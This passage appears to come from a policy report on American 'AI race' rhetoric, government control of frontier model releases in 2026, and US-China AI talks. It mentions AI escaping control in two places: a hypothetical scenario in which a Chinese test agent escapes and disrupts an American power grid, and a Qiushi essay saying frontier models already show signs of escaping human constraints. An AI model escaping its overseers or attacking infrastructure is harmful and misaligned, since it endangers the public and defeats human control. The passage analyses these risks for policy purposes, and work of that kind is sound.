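Individuals have also been accused of being under foreign influence. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Kelly said that American politicians who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such accusations shift attention from the evidence that AI is dangerous to the loyalty of the people who warn about it.

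American talk of a race also affects the debate over AI safety in China. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan in 2025. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening words, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, connects the rhetoric of the AI race to the "yellow peril", a fear dating from the nineteenth century that East Asians would overwhelm the West. She argues that describing the AI rivalry as a clash between civilisations revives this fear and encourages hostility to Asian Americans, who can come to look like agents of a foreign power.

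Her argument does not apply to every criticism of China. A speaker at the Senate's hearings of 2023 and 2024 said that Chinese officials insist AI must reinforce the core values of the Communist Party. The speaker was accurately describing government policy and made no claim there about Chinese people. The problem arises when politicians treat someone's ancestry or nationality as evidence of what that person wants.

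The effect of AI talk on hostility is hard to measure, because the Covid-19 pandemic and older disputes over trade and spying also contributed. The clearest case of harm, the Justice Department's China Initiative, came before the current debate. The department ran this campaign against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022 and ended it after complaints that it made researchers of Chinese descent into suspects. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, over his ties to China, then dropped the case. Scientists who feared similar treatment had a reason to work elsewhere, which would leave the United States with fewer of the engineers it needs to use AI widely.

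## Summits, safety talks and government control of AI models in 2026

In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. For more than a year the Trump administration argued that rules would hold America back, most visibly in the fight over state laws. But in June 2026 it began deciding when American companies could release their best models, and in September it agreed to regular talks with China about the risks of AI. Both steps suggest that the administration cared about more than winning a race.

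### Control over model releases

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, including one that was 27 years old. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026).

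The scheme was voluntary on paper, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The legal website Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one anyway without a new act of Congress or an existing law that authorized it, and the order cited no such law.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Americans lost access too, probably because a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses its website. Both models became available again on 1 July.

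OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman told his followers that this was "bad news" and that the government had requested the limit. On 8 July the administration allowed a general release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials choosing which companies could use new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

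Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, repeated the charge in Lawfare in October. The title of *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) refers to a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's think tank is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the order as setting up involuntary preapproval. The description fits GPT-5.6, which OpenAI showed to the government and did not release widely until officials agreed. But an ordinary licence comes with a published standard and a way to appeal. The administration finished its framework in early August and kept it secret, and The Information reported in November that it was still refusing to release details. Conner warns that a president could secretly give his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny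 it to the other party.

People disagree about why officials acted against Anthropic. The withdrawal followed a hacking incident linked to China, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real motive was the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The quarrel is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because officials also made a request to OpenAI two weeks later, and OpenAI had no such quarrel with the government. But OpenAI got gentler treatment, so the quarrel may have made officials harsher toward Anthropic even if they would have acted anyway.

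A government racing China has good reason to keep its best models away from Chinese spies, so fear of hackers is compatible with wanting to win. But the controls also kept those models from American firms and foreign customers, which set the United States back in adoption and market share. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, warned that the restrictions could let Chinese companies win at both developing and selling models.

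The delays were short compared with the American lead, which Kahl had put at about six months. GPT-5.6, for example, waited 12 days for its general release. The damage to trust may be more serious. A Brazilian bank that lost access to Claude for 19 days because of a decision in Washington would have a reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model in reserve, since no government can withdraw it.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

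The talks with China began before these controls. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years, and he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

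China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that a US team led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with a Chinese team shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, the American one in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the American list's points on AI.

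The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. There is less in writing about that meeting. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account. Most of the rest comes from remarks Trump and Bessent made afterwards, reported in RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) ("Trump reports agreement with Xi Jinping on AI safety measures") and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

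| Subject | In both governments' accounts of the September summit | In one side's account only, or said aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due by the end of November | Bessent, 10 November: the two sides expect to share methods of testing models before release |
| Emergencies | A channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | Bessent: either side should be able to send prompt warnings |
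| Name of the technology | Nothing | White House: both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" |
| Human control | Nothing | Xi, 19 November: AI must always remain under human control. Bessent, 20 November: humans must take part in military decisions |
| Joint safeguards | Nothing | Trump, by 20 November: the two countries will work out joint safety measures |

The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while most researchers keep the term for something that does not yet exist. A promise about "super intelligence" could therefore cover every military computer program that learns from data, or no existing program. The Chinese list refers to an "AI Dialogue" and does not mention a change of name.

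Bessent's description of the military understanding is also loose. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would require a sailor's approval before a ship's automatic guns could shoot down an incoming missile, and the second would not. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The White House was more careful in November 2024, when it put in writing that President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

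Both governments put the incident channel in writing, but without the details that would make it useful. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

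### Chinese views of the race

The fullest Chinese criticism of the race framing is *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao argues that the framing puts speed first, which makes sharing safety information politically awkward. It also encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

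Her most original point is that when an AI system fails, other countries may not be able to tell the failure from an attack. Suppose a Chinese company tests an agent that looks for software weaknesses, and the agent escapes and disrupts an American power company's network. American officials would see a Chinese program attacking their grid and have little time to work out why. If they already believed that China was racing to dominate them, they would be more likely to assume the attack was deliberate.

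The complaint in Shanghai about the 2025 American plan fits her argument, because the plan undercut the Chinese advocates of safeguards, who are the people most likely to support an agreement. But that is one person's account, and it is not evidence that any Chinese policy changed as a result.

China's state media use the race framing too. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). They cited the AI partnerships that China had announced in July with 28 countries. American officials who read this will expect a proposal for talks to look like weakness. Liu and Widder found a similar pattern in reactions to DeepSeek. American officials took its use of Nvidia chips as proof that export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhua took it as proof that the controls had failed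 and China should rely on itself. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were more sober, pointing out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

Communist Party writers have begun to discuss loss of control bluntly. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, the November essay in *Qiushi* that warned of an intelligence explosion, also says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

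The *Qiushi* essay suggests that the Party now allows its officials to take the danger seriously. A sceptic could say that such warnings suit a country that is behind and wants its rival to slow down, but *Qiushi* is written in Chinese for Party officials, so it would be an odd place to try to frighten Americans. The essay is not a policy, and China has not said that it would limit its own companies' research because of this danger.

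### The case against an agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is generally sceptical of arms control. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants an agreement because it is behind in models and chips, and so gains if everyone slows down, and because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. Their precedents are Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear arms. An even better one would be the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed while secretly running an enormous germ-weapons programme.

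They also think inspectors could not check compliance, because the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. (According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.) They would deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people instead of negotiating, and they think the resulting advantage could last five to ten years.

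The argument is strong against a treaty capping how capable models can be. It is weaker as a case for the paper's alternative, denying chips to China, because that also depends on knowing where the chips are. The paper itself describes a prosecution in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through the cloud.

It also has little bearing on agreements that leave little to gain by cheating. China would not improve its models by failing to report an accident, for example. The risk with a channel for reporting incidents is that nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

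### Subjects on which agreement looks possible

Xiao accepts that a grand bargain is unrealistic and proposes four small steps:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate whether models are safe;
- exercises in which both sides rehearse an AI failure that one might mistake for an attack;
- talks about terms, so that each side knows what the other means;
- a way to communicate about incidents, especially when the cause is uncertain.

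Her list is close to what the governments have been discussing. They have agreed in principle to the incident channel, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as expecting them to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release. Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's 2017 plan, predicted in July that officials would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The quarrel over "super intelligence" suggests that agreeing on terms will be difficult. Neither government's September list includes joint exercises.

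Exchanges about testing may be the most promising, because both governments now check models before release. Since 2023 China has required companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator, mainly to control the chatbots' political content, so the two countries would at first be comparing different kinds of test. They would also have to withhold some details, because a detailed account of how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen partly explains how to get that help from it.

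The incident channel would have a similar trust problem, because a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. A warning would be most convincing if it came before the other side noticed any damage and included technical details that helped stop it. Officials could agree on those requirements in advance without revealing anything about their best models.

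### Whether the race framing has hindered the talks

Events in late 2026 suggest that race language does not make talks impossible. In September, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and in the same month he and Xi set up the dialogue. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days later. Bessent said the understanding about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The truce is still fragile, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip limits would test it.

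The Biden administration's milder language had not achieved much either. It held only one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

New models may explain the change in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks before Trump went to Beijing, and both governments have reason to fear a model that can break into any country's computers. But trade is another explanation. Bessent was negotiating both tariffs and AI with China in the same months, and the leaders would probably have met several times in 2026 even without Mythos.

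The race framing has had a clearer effect on what the two sides are willing to agree to. Reuters reported that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump himself gave the race as his reason, which is better evidence of the framing's effect than any inference from timing. The framing may also have caused delay, since almost ten months passed between the American plan and the Beijing summit, although the two countries were also fighting over tariffs for much of that period.

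Nothing that both governments have put in writing would slow AI development in either country. They can hold talks, warn each other and compare tests while their companies build models as fast as before. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
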